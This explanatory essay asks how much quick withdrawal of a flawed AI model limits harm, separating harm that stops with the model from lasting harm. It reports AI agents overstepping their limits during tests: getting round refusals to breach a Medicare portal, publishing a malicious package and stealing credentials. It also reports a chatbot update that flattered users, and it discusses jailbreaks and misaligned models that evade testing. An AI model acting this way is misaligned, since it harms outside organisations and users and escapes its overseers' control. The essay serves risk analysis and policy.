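# Stock and Flow Harms: How to Judge What Fast Withdrawal of a Flawed AI Model Is Worth

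## The claim that quick withdrawal keeps AI failures cheap

AI developers sometimes discover a serious fault in a model only after people have begun using it. They usually respond with a withdrawal, or rollback, which means taking the model or one version of it out of use, usually by returning users to an earlier version. How much harm this prevents depends partly on how fast it happens and partly on the kind of harm. Switching the model off stops some harm, but other harm continues through things the model has already produced.

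Two invented chatbots show the difference. After an update, the first starts flattering its users, praising hopeless business plans and agreeing with whatever the user typed last. (A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had this fault in April 2025, and the company rolled it back.) The developer restores the previous version after four days, and the flattery stops. A few users may have acted on it, for instance by resigning from a job, but most of the harm consisted of bad conversations, which are over. A clinic uses the second chatbot, which can read the clinic's files. It posts a patient's medical record on a public web page, including the patient's name and diagnosis. The clinic shuts the chatbot down within ten minutes, but strangers have already copied the record, and the shutdown doesn't remove their copies.

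The flattery is a flow harm, meaning harm that accrues only while the flawed model is in use. The published record is a stock harm, meaning harm that continues after withdrawal because the model has already produced lasting effects. The difference matters when judging a common defence of releasing AI systems before their makers know all their faults.

### Releasing models in order to learn from them

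Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in successive steps, so that developers can correct the faults they find in use before stronger systems follow. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues for it in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which was new when Fortune (2025) reported on it in March of that year. OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or beats people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single jump. On that view, a company should treat present systems with far more caution than their power seems to warrant, because it has no other systems to practise on. OpenAI accordingly held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now regards the first such intelligence as one point along a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the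 current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI attaches some conditions to iterative deployment. It writes that lessons from earlier models are useful for later ones but not definitive, and that it can imagine models so risky that it would limit them to trusted users or controlled settings. It nonetheless remains confident in the method. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, later restored it with more monitoring, and concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

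The economist Joshua Gans makes a version of the argument from outside the companies. Gans (2024) concludes that if regulators can learn which of AI's possible harms are serious only by watching real adoption, that generally favours adopting AI faster, because the harms surface sooner and the regulators can react sooner. He adds that the case is stronger when adoption is potentially reversible.

Developers can learn a great deal from failures, but learning this way isn't safe if the failures do ruinous harm. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, gives the plainest statement of why the harm might be limited. In April 2025 he reviewed on the forum LessWrong OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests for the most dangerous capabilities and guards against them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote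 that biological, chemical and cyber misuse seem "relatively low-stakes", at least for models released through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on computers the developer controls. He argued that such models "can be undeployed if clearly misused", and that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse does.

Put together, these remarks amount to an argument of four steps.

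1. Faults that tests miss show up when people use the model.
2. The developer notices them soon, while they are still doing damage on a small scale.
3. The developer can then withdraw the model quickly.
4. So a fault does little harm before the developer corrects it.

None of these writers makes the whole argument. OpenAI argues at length for step 1 but never claims that quick withdrawal keeps the harm from failures small. It comes closest when it lists monitoring after release among its defences and insists that people must be able to "intervene and deactivate capabilities as needed" in systems that run outside central infrastructure. Stein-Perlman supplies steps 2 and 3, but only for some kinds of misuse, in a post that is otherwise critical of OpenAI.

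He also identifies cases where step 2 would fail. OpenAI proposes to show that its safeguards work partly by counting the jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that it found in earlier releases. Stein-Perlman doubts that this count is good evidence of how a new model would hold up against a sophisticated team that keeps attacking it, and he thinks the method makes no sense where misuse by even one team would be unacceptable. He also worries that a future misaligned model, one that acts against its makers' intentions, might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurs during testing. In either case, the failure that reveals the problem could itself cause severe harm.

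Step 3 also has weaknesses. A developer that has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot withdraw it, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. Even when people use a model through an interface, withdrawing it can hurt those who have done nothing wrong. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a developer can make corrections after release by blocking particular users, limiting how many prompts they can send, filtering harmful outputs, prohibiting high-stakes uses or, at the extreme, shutting the model down. Restricting access may be difficult, according to the same summary, because users may come to depend on what a new model can do.

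Other critics dispute the premises of iterative deployment. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, told readers of OpenAI's statement that the company was rewriting its own history. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, strongly disagrees with several of OpenAI's key assumptions.

Even if steps 1 to 3 all hold, step 4 follows only with a further assumption, usually unstated, that harm ends when use ends. The flattering chatbot fits this assumption well enough. The clinic's chatbot fits steps 1 to 3 but not this assumption. Its fault showed in use, and the clinic noticed within minutes and shut it down without difficulty, but almost all of the harm to the patient was still to come. The distinction between stock and flow harm therefore bears on the move from step 3 to step 4. It casts doubt on how much harm a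 fast reaction prevents, but not on whether deployment reveals faults or whether developers can react fast.

### Baths, noise and DDT

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the litres of water in a bath. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the litres per minute coming out of the tap. If the bath has overflowed, closing the tap ends the noise of running water at once, but the water on the floor keeps soaking into the boards until it dries or somebody mops it up. Withdrawing an AI model is like closing the tap. It ends flow harm at once, like the noise, but stock harm continues, like the damage from the water already on the floor.

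Withdrawing a flawed model quickly also reduces the harm that remains afterwards, because less of it builds up. It helps very little if all of that harm happens at once, which is roughly what happened at the clinic.

Environmental economists drew this distinction because the right policy for a pollutant depends on it. Keeler, Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Optimal Control of Pollution*, asked how much pollution a society should accept over time, and separated pollutants that do their damage as a stock from those that do it as a flow. Their extreme example of a flow was noise, which decays so fast that no stock builds up, so controlling the source controls the harm. The insecticide DDT, by contrast, is useful to farmers as a flow but harmful as an accumulated stock. Phaneuf and Requate (2023), in *Accumulating Pollutants*, similarly contrast noise, which does harm directly through its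 "instantaneous flow", with greenhouse gases, which do harm through the amount that has accumulated. Withdrawing a stock pollutant can leave the accumulated stock behind. The United States banned the use of DDT in the early 1970s, but Goodstein, Wong and Polasky (2025), in *Economics and the Environment*, point out that everyone alive still carries residues of it in their fat cells.

A footnote in the 1972 paper comes even closer to the case of AI. It cites the economist Matthew Edel, who used "contamination" for damage that depends on continued use of equipment and "overdurability" for damage that continues after use stops, because the equipment itself remains and is costly or impossible to remove. Applied to a model and its outputs, these terms mean very nearly the same as flow harm and stock harm.

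The economists' mathematics is simple at its core. Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, start from the observation that most important pollutants persist, so that the damage at any moment depends mainly on the existing stock and much less on what the polluters are emitting just then. With time measured in years, they write the stock as

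S(t+1) = Δ · S(t) + x(t), where Δ = e^(−δ).

Here S is the stock, x is the year's emissions and Δ is the fraction of the old stock that survives into the next year. The symbol δ is the decay rate, which for AI will stand for the share of a model's lasting effects that disappears, or that people clean up, per unit of time. For carbon dioxide, Hoel and Karp use a δ of 0.005 a year, so 99.5 per cent of the stock is still there a year later. If all emissions stopped, x would be zero and the stock would shrink only by decay, taking about 139 years to halve. For noise, δ is so large that Δ is practically zero, and the stock consists only of what the source has just emitted.

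Whether something counts as a stock or a flow depends on how fast it fades and on the time scale considered. Lieb (2004), in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve and Flow versus Stock Pollution*, notes that sulphur dioxide stays in the air for one to four days and carbon monoxide for one to three months, against about 125 years for carbon dioxide. Strictly speaking, all three are stock pollutants, but over decades sulphur dioxide behaves like a flow, and Lieb treats it as one. The same approximation is reasonable for AI. If a faulty model leaves a wrong answer on a help page that refreshes every hour, and the developer needs three days to withdraw the model, the wrong answer can be counted as a flow harm.

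The comparison with carbon is limited because carbon is measured in tonnes, while no common unit exists for a leaked record, a bad line of code and a decision to resign. Also, not every stock shrinks when its source stops. Keeler and his co-authors note in passing that the decay rate for bacterial contamination may be negative, so the stock grows by itself. A harmful image that strangers keep copying and reposting behaves more like the bacteria than like carbon dioxide, because it continues to spread however quickly the model is withdrawn.

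Another result in Lieb's paper raises a problem for the claim that quick withdrawal limits the harm of AI failures. He models a succession of short-sighted governments, each of which cares only about the people alive during its term. They clean up the flow pollutant once it becomes bad enough but never clean up the stock pollutant, whose damage falls on later generations. He adds a political reason for this: voters see the benefits of cutting a flow pollutant straight away but hardly perceive the benefits of cutting a stock pollutant. This is a theoretical model of governments and pollution, and it proves nothing about AI companies. But a developer has a similar incentive if its critics focus on how fast it withdraws an AI model and say less about the harm that remains afterward.

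### Why "irreversible" is too narrow a word

Writers on AI mostly divide harms differently, into reversible and irreversible ones. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a capability gets the closest tracking only if, among other conditions, the harm it could cause is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure could remedy it. (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company has since been rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.) Fast withdrawal is of little use against such harms, and OpenAI asks for safeguards before it releases models with these capabilities. *Beyond Remediation*, a proposal for AI regulation, defines "effectively irreversible harm" as harm after which nobody could feasibly restore functional equivalence within the time horizons that matter for governance. It reserves heavier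 precautions for this kind of harm and leaves the rest to ordinary remediation.

These are sensible ways to single out the worst cases, but they are less help in judging a withdrawal, because "reversible" can describe either a deployment or its effects. Gans's condition concerns whether society can go back on adopting AI. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of his paper, describes the condition as being able to "'un-deploy' AI or fix its ills down the track". Undeploying a model ends its flow harm. Fixing its ills means repairing the effects the model has already had, and someone has to do that work and pay for it. A developer may be able to withdraw a model in an afternoon but have no way to undo the effects it had while deployed.

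Stock harm is therefore the wider class, since it includes everything irreversible that outlasts the model, such as the patient's diagnosis in the hands of strangers, and also a large amount of harm that fades or that people can undo. Keeler and his co-authors built one model of harm that people can undo and one of harm that only fades. In the first, society can spend part of its output on cleaning up the pollutant, as towns do with dirty water. In the second, it can only stop producing the pollutant and wait for natural decay, and if the stock is already above a critical level, the best policy is to stop completely until it has fallen far enough. Both pollutants are reversible, but they keep doing damage after the source has stopped, for as long as the cleaning or the decay takes.

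Suppose a coding assistant has a fault that has led it to write the same insecure login check into a thousand programs, and its developer withdraws it the day the fault comes to light. The harm is reversible by any ordinary standard, because programmers can rewrite every check, but an intruder can get into each program until its check is rewritten. Someone who sorts failures only into reversible and irreversible will group this one with the flattering chatbot, although rolling back the model stops the flattery but leaves the thousand insecure checks in place.

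## Sorting harms by whether they stop when the model stops

A developer can separate stock harm from flow harm in a real failure by imagining that the model stopped this minute and asking who would still suffer from the failure tomorrow, and who would in a year. Everything else continues as normal, so programmers keep fixing bugs at their usual pace and web pages keep refreshing, but nobody starts a special clean-up. Otherwise a developer who planned a clean-up could credit the withdrawal with what the clean-up achieves.

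### Listing the effects

The developer has to ask whether each effect of the failure stops when the model stops, so the first step is to list the effects. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of more than 200 AI incidents for a Georgetown University research centre, uses the term "chain of harm" for the events that lead from the deployment of an AI system to a harmful outcome. The list can start with that chain, but it has to continue past the outcome that made the failure an incident. It should also cover what recipients did with each output, where the output ended up, and who copied it.

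Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give an invented example of a chatbot's output having effects outside the conversation. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. One part of the system looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and the process ends with a formal report on file. If the company switched the chatbot off that evening, the conversation would end but the report would remain. A developer who recorded only that the chatbot had overreacted would leave out the report, which is the lasting harm.

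A harm is stock harm if the person is still worse off at a later date than if the failure had never happened. A death or a lost home meets this test. An afternoon wasted on useless answers usually does not, because although the lost time is permanent, by the next day the user is about as well off as he would have been otherwise.

The answers fall into four kinds.

- Harm that stops at once. Nobody is worse off tomorrow, or only trivially. This is flow harm.
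- Lasting effects that fade. People are worse off tomorrow, but fewer of them, or less badly, in a year.
- Lasting effects that stay. The harm in a year is about as bad as it is tomorrow.
- Lasting effects that grow or spread by themselves. More people are worse off in a year than tomorrow, although the model has done nothing in between.

The last three are all stock harms. The decay rate δ is positive for effects that fade, close to zero for effects that stay, and negative for effects that grow.

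### A package that 15 outside systems ran

An AI agent, which carries out tasks on computers as well as answering questions, can cause lasting effects without a person acting on its output. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed such a case in July 2026. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The test machines had a live internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about, and the models had been told in their instructions that there was none.

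In one of the three incidents, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into more of its infrastructure.

If Anthropic had stopped the model right after it published the package, other people's computers would still have gone on installing the package from the registry. The effect kept growing for the hour the package was available, until PyPI's own security systems removed it. Stopping the model right after publication might still have prevented the later intrusion, which the model itself carried out with the security company's credentials.

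The exposure of the credentials is a lasting effect, but the company can end it by changing them once it knows it should. The harm from what the model reached with them is harder to judge. If the model copied confidential material and someone else later obtained the copy, changing the passwords would not help. Anthropic's account gives no sign of that, and it describes the model as working only on the task the test set. The lasting harm may therefore have been modest, but it depended on what the model did with its access and how quickly the registry reacted, and very little on stopping the model.

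### Twelve failures sorted

The table below sorts twelve common types of failure by the kind of effect that causes most of the harm still to come when the model stops. The sorting is a judgement about what is typical, and particular cases will differ.

| Failure | Main kind of effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Stops at once | The harm ends when the service, or an earlier version of it, runs again. Work that missed a deadline in the meantime is an exception. |
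| Rude or useless answers | Stops at once | An answer does its harm while somebody reads it, and the withdrawn model produces no more of them. |
| Wrong advice acted on | Fades or stays | It depends on the act. A spoiled dinner is over by the next meal, but a sold house is gone. |
| Biased screening decisions | Fades | New wrong decisions stop at once. People whom the model has already turned down remain so until someone reviews their cases or they find something else. |
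| Disclosed private data | Stays | Nobody can make a reader forget, and copies lie beyond the developer's reach. The owner of a leaked password can at least change it. |
| Disclosed hazardous information | Stays or grows | Withdrawal denies the information to the next person who asks. Those who already have it can keep it and pass it on. |
| Insecure code merged into products | Fades | The weakness remains in each program until somebody rewrites it. It grows instead if other programmers copy the code. |
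| Deleted records | Stays | Without a backup the records are gone. With a good one, the harm fades in hours or days. |
| False citations in published work | Fades slowly or grows | Some readers see a correction. Others copy the citation into work of their own. |
| Changed beliefs | Fades or stays | Other sources may correct a false belief, but its holder may also act on it or persuade somebody else. |
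| Stored instructions that outlive a model update | Stays | Some assistants keep notes or settings between sessions. The replacement model reads the same ones and can repeat the harm until somebody deletes them. |
| Model's own weights copied away | Grows | Whoever holds a copy can run the model and make more copies. The developer's shutdown affects only its own computers. |

Of the failures in the table, only outages and bad answers mainly cause harm that stops at once. The table counts types of failure, not how often each happens, so it doesn't show that most AI failures do lasting harm. Useless answers are surely far more common than stolen weights. Incident records can't establish the proportions either. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, depends on journalists' reports and so overrepresents cases that attract attention.

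Several rows have documented cases, and some are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Hoffmann describes how antisemitic groups online labelled pictures of portable ovens as Jewish baby strollers, so that Google's image search put the ovens at the top of the results for that phrase. Changing the ranking would immediately stop the offence to people searching, but the labelled pictures would still be on the web, where another search engine that matched words the same way could pick them up.

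In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay it, and he was out of pocket for over a year until a tribunal in British Columbia ordered compensation in February 2024. Taking the chatbot down on the day of the conversation would have protected later passengers but would not have prevented his loss.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The other side could not find the decisions, and in 2023 the judge fined the lawyers $5,000. The false citations did not last long because the opponent in a lawsuit has a strong reason to look up every case in a filing. An invented reference in a minor journal article may have no such reader, and then it stays in print for others to copy.

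Shutting down a model does least to limit the harm from exposed private data and stolen weights. In another of Anthropic's three incidents, the one it considers most serious, a model got into a database that held several hundred rows of a real company's production data, and extracted credentials. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

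### A biased hiring screen

Biased screening can have several kinds of effect at once. Suppose an employer uses an AI model to sift job applications, and the model marks down people with gaps in their employment history, most of them women who took time off to raise children. Each week it turns away 40 people whom a fair screen would have sent to interview, and five of them would have got a job. After ten weeks somebody notices the pattern and the employer switches the model off.

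The screening is a flow. In week eleven the model rejects nobody, and the 40 people whom it would have turned away get their interviews. By then, however, it has turned away 400 people, and 50 of them have lost a job that they would otherwise have had. Switching off the model does nothing for any of them. The lost jobs are a stock, to which the screening added five a week. (Other applicants got those jobs, so the employer has as many staff as before. The harm falls on the people whom the model passed over for a bad reason.)

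How long this stock lasts depends on the labour market. If half of those still without comparable work find it in each three-month period, 25 of the 50 are still without it after three months and about three after a year. The stock of lost jobs then decays with a δ of about 2.8 a year. The lost wages may leave these people poorer for longer. The effect is permanent for an applicant who needed the job to renew a visa and has since had to leave the country.

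Two more effects come from the employer's own records. If its software automatically discards applications from anyone rejected in the past year, some of the 400 will apply again in week twenty and be rejected again, this time by software that uses no AI. And if the employer trains its next screening model on records of whom it hired and rejected, the new model may learn the same preference and turn away people who never applied while the old one was running. This second effect grows, and it may be hard to trace because the faulty model will have been withdrawn long before.

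The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, uses biased hiring as an example in its material on HUDERIA, its method for assessing the risks of AI systems. The Council's *HUDERIA* (2024), which announces the method, suggests adjusting the algorithm or adding human oversight. These are sensible responses that act on the flow of new harm. To reduce the stock of past harm, the employer would have to go back through the 400 applications, invite people to interview where it still has vacancies, and delete the rejections from its records.

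*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks eleven classes of harm by how hard they are to reverse. It ranks financial and occupational harm as the easiest, because restitution, a new job, insurance or welfare can make up for most of it. That partly fits the 50 lost jobs, but the paper also notes that systemic exclusion can make such harm last longer. If many employers buy the same screening model, the people it marks down will face it again at the next firm, and the assumption that half of them find work every three months is far too hopeful.

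### When the answer changes

As with pollutants, the sorting depends on the time scale. An effect with a δ of 0.5 a year has 99.9 per cent of its original size left after a day, 61 per cent after a year and less than 1 per cent after ten years. An engineer deciding tonight whether to roll back a model can reasonably treat that effect as lasting, while a regulator looking back over a decade will find that it faded. Each harm should therefore be sorted over a stated period that suits the decision. To judge whether a failure did little harm, the period has to cover its longest-lasting effect, which may be decades away in the case of a child's leaked medical record.

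Whether a harm stops when the model stops also depends on whose harm the developer counts. After the clinic's chatbot published a patient's diagnosis, the company that supplied it may lose a customer and pay a settlement, but its losses then end while the patient's harm continues. When a developer rolls back a chatbot that flatters people, the harm to users is mostly over, but the damage to the company's reputation may go on for months. A developer who mixes its own harm with other people's can reach a wrong conclusion in good faith, so the list needs separate entries for the people the failure affected.

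Those people also differ in how easily they recover. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal that the Alan Turing Institute prepared for the Council of Europe, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) ask assessors to find out which groups would recover less easily from each harm. They point out that members of vulnerable groups are often less resilient. If an applicant with savings and another whose visa is running out receive the same rejection on the same day, the effect fades only for the first. An average over the two would describe neither, so it is better to list them separately.

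*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) gives a similar rule for rights. The assessor must judge the effect on each right separately, and a small effect on one cannot make up for a large effect on another. For example, protecting personal data well does not make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable.

Harm that nobody has noticed yet is the hardest to sort. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April 2026. Anthropic began looking through its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found all three incidents. Anyone who had gone through the four kinds in May would have wrongly written that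 nobody was suffering.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached could not have corrected this, because they had not detected the activity, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan and The Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, so it was not yet known whether that organisation had noticed anything or was still exposed.

Khan and Prithula call the delay before a harm appears "manifestation latency". Insecure code is a typical case, because a weak login check does no harm until an intruder finds it. Hoffmann adds harms that may never show up as incidents, such as students relying too much on AI and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

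A developer can allow for latent harm by treating "nobody" and "nobody that we know of" as different answers. The first is justified only if someone has looked, for instance by searching the logs for other outputs with the same fault or by asking the organisations whose systems the model affected. Until then, the entry should count as a lasting effect of unknown size. This will sometimes overstate the harm, but the opposite mistake is worse, because a developer who records an unexamined effect as harm that has stopped has no reason to look for it.

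### What scales of remediability add

Human rights specialists have for some time graded harms by how well people can recover from them. Leslie and colleagues define remediability as the ability to restore people to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one. They grade it on a four-degree scale adapted from a 2021 paper by Mantelero and Esposito.

Remediability is very low if the harm may be irreversible, as with death or long-term psychological illness. It is low if people can overcome the harm only with serious difficulty and lasting effects, as with economic loss or worsening health. It is medium if people can overcome the harm despite some difficulty, as with extra costs or stress, and high if the harm is an annoyance or time spent correcting information.

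The remediability scale accounts for how much effort recovery takes and who must make it, which the four kinds leave out. Two effects may both fade within a year, one because the victim forgets about it and the other because she spends every weekend on the phone to her bank. But the scale does not measure what a withdrawal would achieve. Irritation at a rude chatbot and a false entry in a credit file that takes an hour to correct would both have high remediability, but switching off the model ends only the irritation. A permanent injury and a set of stolen weights might both have very low remediability, but only the weights can go on producing new victims.

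A developer that followed the proposal in order during the first hours of a failure would also reach the remediability scale late. Leslie and colleagues leave remediability out of their preliminary risk score and add it when the people affected can take part in the assessment. The preliminary score adds the gravity of the harm (1 to 4), the number of people it could affect (0.5 to 2) and its likelihood (1 to 4). In their sample report, a possible threat to life scores 4 for gravity, 1 for the number of people affected and 2 for likelihood. The total of 7 counts as a high risk.

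Duration still affects this score through the definitions of gravity. Harm that lastingly degrades a person's dignity or integrity counts as critical and scores 3, while harm that does so temporarily counts as serious and scores 2. These definitions make it hard to score an intense harm that ends when the model stops, or a mild one that lasts for years.

Later versions place duration elsewhere. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which is guidance without legal force, defines the severity of an impact by its scale, scope and reversibility, and includes time frame under scope. Mantelero divides severity into the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome and reverse it, and notes that assessors usually count duration as part of gravity. Each arrangement is defensible, but none requires the assessor to separate harm that ends when the system stops from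 harm that doesn't. That is understandable, since these methods are mainly meant for deciding how much care a system needs before anyone uses it.

The European Union's AI Act is blunter. When the EU considers whether to add a type of system to its list of high-risk uses, one factor is how easily people can correct or reverse the system's results. Under the Act, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". Mantelero thinks this is too rigid, and gives the counterexample of a companion robot that uses discriminatory language in a classroom, where the teacher can step in and put things right.

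He is right about the robot, and a developer who applied the Act's rule to the table above would have to treat a rude remark the same way as a published diagnosis. But something like the Act's presumption is sensible for harm that nobody has examined yet, which means counting unknown effects as lasting.

Khan and Prithula come closest to the four kinds, because they rate reversibility and duration separately. They class duration as short-term, medium-term (one to ten years) or long-term (generations or forever). They also list feedback loops, in which a harm reinforces itself, among the things that make harm worse, which roughly matches effects that grow.

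Their ranking is weak because it applies to whole classes of harm. Digital and technological harm, in seventh place, includes both lost data that a backup can restore and surveillance that may be impossible to undo. Some notes in their table also appear to be in the wrong row, since the one for damage to physical infrastructure discusses data breaches and software failures. The ranking is a useful reminder of what to look for, but it can't replace examining the particular effect.

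The scales are most useful after the sorting, when applied only to the lasting effects. In the clinic's case, strangers keep their copies of the diagnosis and may pass them on, and the remediability of that harm is very low. The patient may also spend several afternoons asking websites to take the record down. That effect fades, and its remediability is medium or high. The clinic could do this work itself, and it should start soon, because a record on one website today may be on fifty next month. Leslie and colleagues cite a United Nations principle that businesses should deal first with the most severe harms and with those that delay would make impossible to remedy.

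## Timing a withdrawal from first harm to last use

A developer who has sorted a failure's effects knows which of them a withdrawal can stop. The amount of harm it stops depends on its timing, and the developer can work out that amount afterwards by establishing when five events happened.

1. First harmful use: the flawed model first harms somebody.
2. First signal: a complaint, a tester's doubt or an entry in a log suggests that something is wrong.
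3. Decision: the developer knows that it must withdraw the model.
4. Partial mitigation: the developer reduces the harm while the model is still running. Some failures have no such stage.
5. Last use: nobody uses the flawed model any more.

The exposure time, T, runs from the first harmful use to the last. Detection time is the part before the decision to withdraw the model, and withdrawal time is the part after it. A perfect off switch could cut withdrawal time to almost nothing, but it would not shorten detection time. A signal may also come before anyone is harmed, and if the developer acts on it in time, there is no exposure.

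### Five days of flattery

OpenAI published the dates of the GPT-4o rollback in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy means flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of honesty. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Over the next two days it monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday the fault was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

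People used the flawed version for about five calendar days, three of detection and two of withdrawal. Counting calendar days overstates the value of a faster rollback, because the flattery was milder during the last day and a half, and on the last day OpenAI was already moving users off the flawed version. A fairer unit is a "full day", a day when every user gets the flawed version at full strength. OpenAI gives few exact times, so the table assumes that the main steps happened at noon, that users moved between versions at a steady rate, and that the new system prompt halved the harm.

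| Period | Length in days | Average share of users | Strength of the fault | Full days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, Thursday noon to Friday noon | 1 | Half | Full | 0.5 |
| Monitoring, Friday noon to Sunday noon | 2 | All | Full | 2.0 |
| Fault known, Sunday noon to midnight | 0.5 | All | Full | 0.5 |
| New system prompt, midnight to Monday noon | 0.5 | All | Half | 0.25 |
| Rollback, Monday noon to Tuesday noon | 1 | Half | Half | 0.25 |
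| Total | 5 | | | 3.5 |

An instant rollback at noon on Sunday would have removed the last three periods, or one of the 3.5 full days (29 per cent). The other 71 per cent accrued during detection. If OpenAI already knew at eight on Sunday morning, the share removed rises to a third, and if it knew only at eight in the evening, the share falls to a fifth. The 3.5-day total includes a guess about the effect of the new prompt. If the prompt did nothing, the total would be four full days, and an instant rollback would have removed 38 per cent of them.

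A saving of that size is still worth having, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice of the rollback. But the company would have gained just as much by recognising the fault at noon on Saturday and taking as long as it did to roll the model back.

OpenAI had some warning even before the release, when some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everybody else's, and the group seemed to like the update. OpenAI released it and later described this as "the wrong call".

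The A/B test makes it uncertain when the harm began, since the flattery presumably reached the test users first. They were too few to add much to the total harm. Their approval did more damage because it encouraged OpenAI to release the update, and asking people whether they like a flattering chatbot is a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did little to announce it, so users who found ChatGPT oddly enthusiastic that weekend may not have known that anything had changed.

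### A breach that lasted about an hour

Withdrawal speed mattered far less when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website the following year. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* comes from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026 (still 18 June in the United States), it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

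There it read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and the agency responsible for the portal rated the impact as low.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. Switching off the model as soon as the company found out would have prevented none of the harm at the portal, because the agent had finished there in June.

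An alarm during the run might have stopped the agent in time. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said that the agent had met clear refusals and found a way around them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Those refusals came before the breach, so an alarm could have reacted to them, but it would have had to work within minutes and without waiting for a person to read the logs.

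Earlier detection might also have helped other organisations. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only through a review that it started after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. If it had noticed the June breach at once, it could have tightened its tests before July, though nobody can know whether this would have prevented the attack.

After 12 August, OpenAI took 29 days to tell the Australian government, a further delay that switching off the model could not have shortened. It emailed a public address for security tips, and agency staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI didn't create the weakness, which existed before the agent found it. But for those 29 days OpenAI knew of a way into the portal that the portal's owner didn't know about, and anyone else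 who found it could have used it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not. He said this had allowed the company to warn the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

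That compares with 83 days for Medicare, though it is a single case, reported by the company itself. Australian law does not yet set a deadline. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of AI-related cyber risks. The recommendations call for officials to consider time limits for reporting incidents but create no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

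### A feature withdrawn after three days of argument

Detection time can be long even when nobody has hidden anything. Meta announced its image generator Muse Image at 11.05 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 7 July 2026. Users could tag a public Instagram account to let the model use its pictures as a reference for new ones. Meta had included every adult with a public account without telling them, according to Geo News' *Meta pulls new Muse Image AI tool* (2026). The OECD AI incident monitor's entry on the feature, *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), is dated 8 July.

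By 3.45 p.m. on Friday 10 July, Meta had added a note to its original announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), saying that the feature was no longer available. If the feature went live with the announcement, people could use it for at most three days and five hours.

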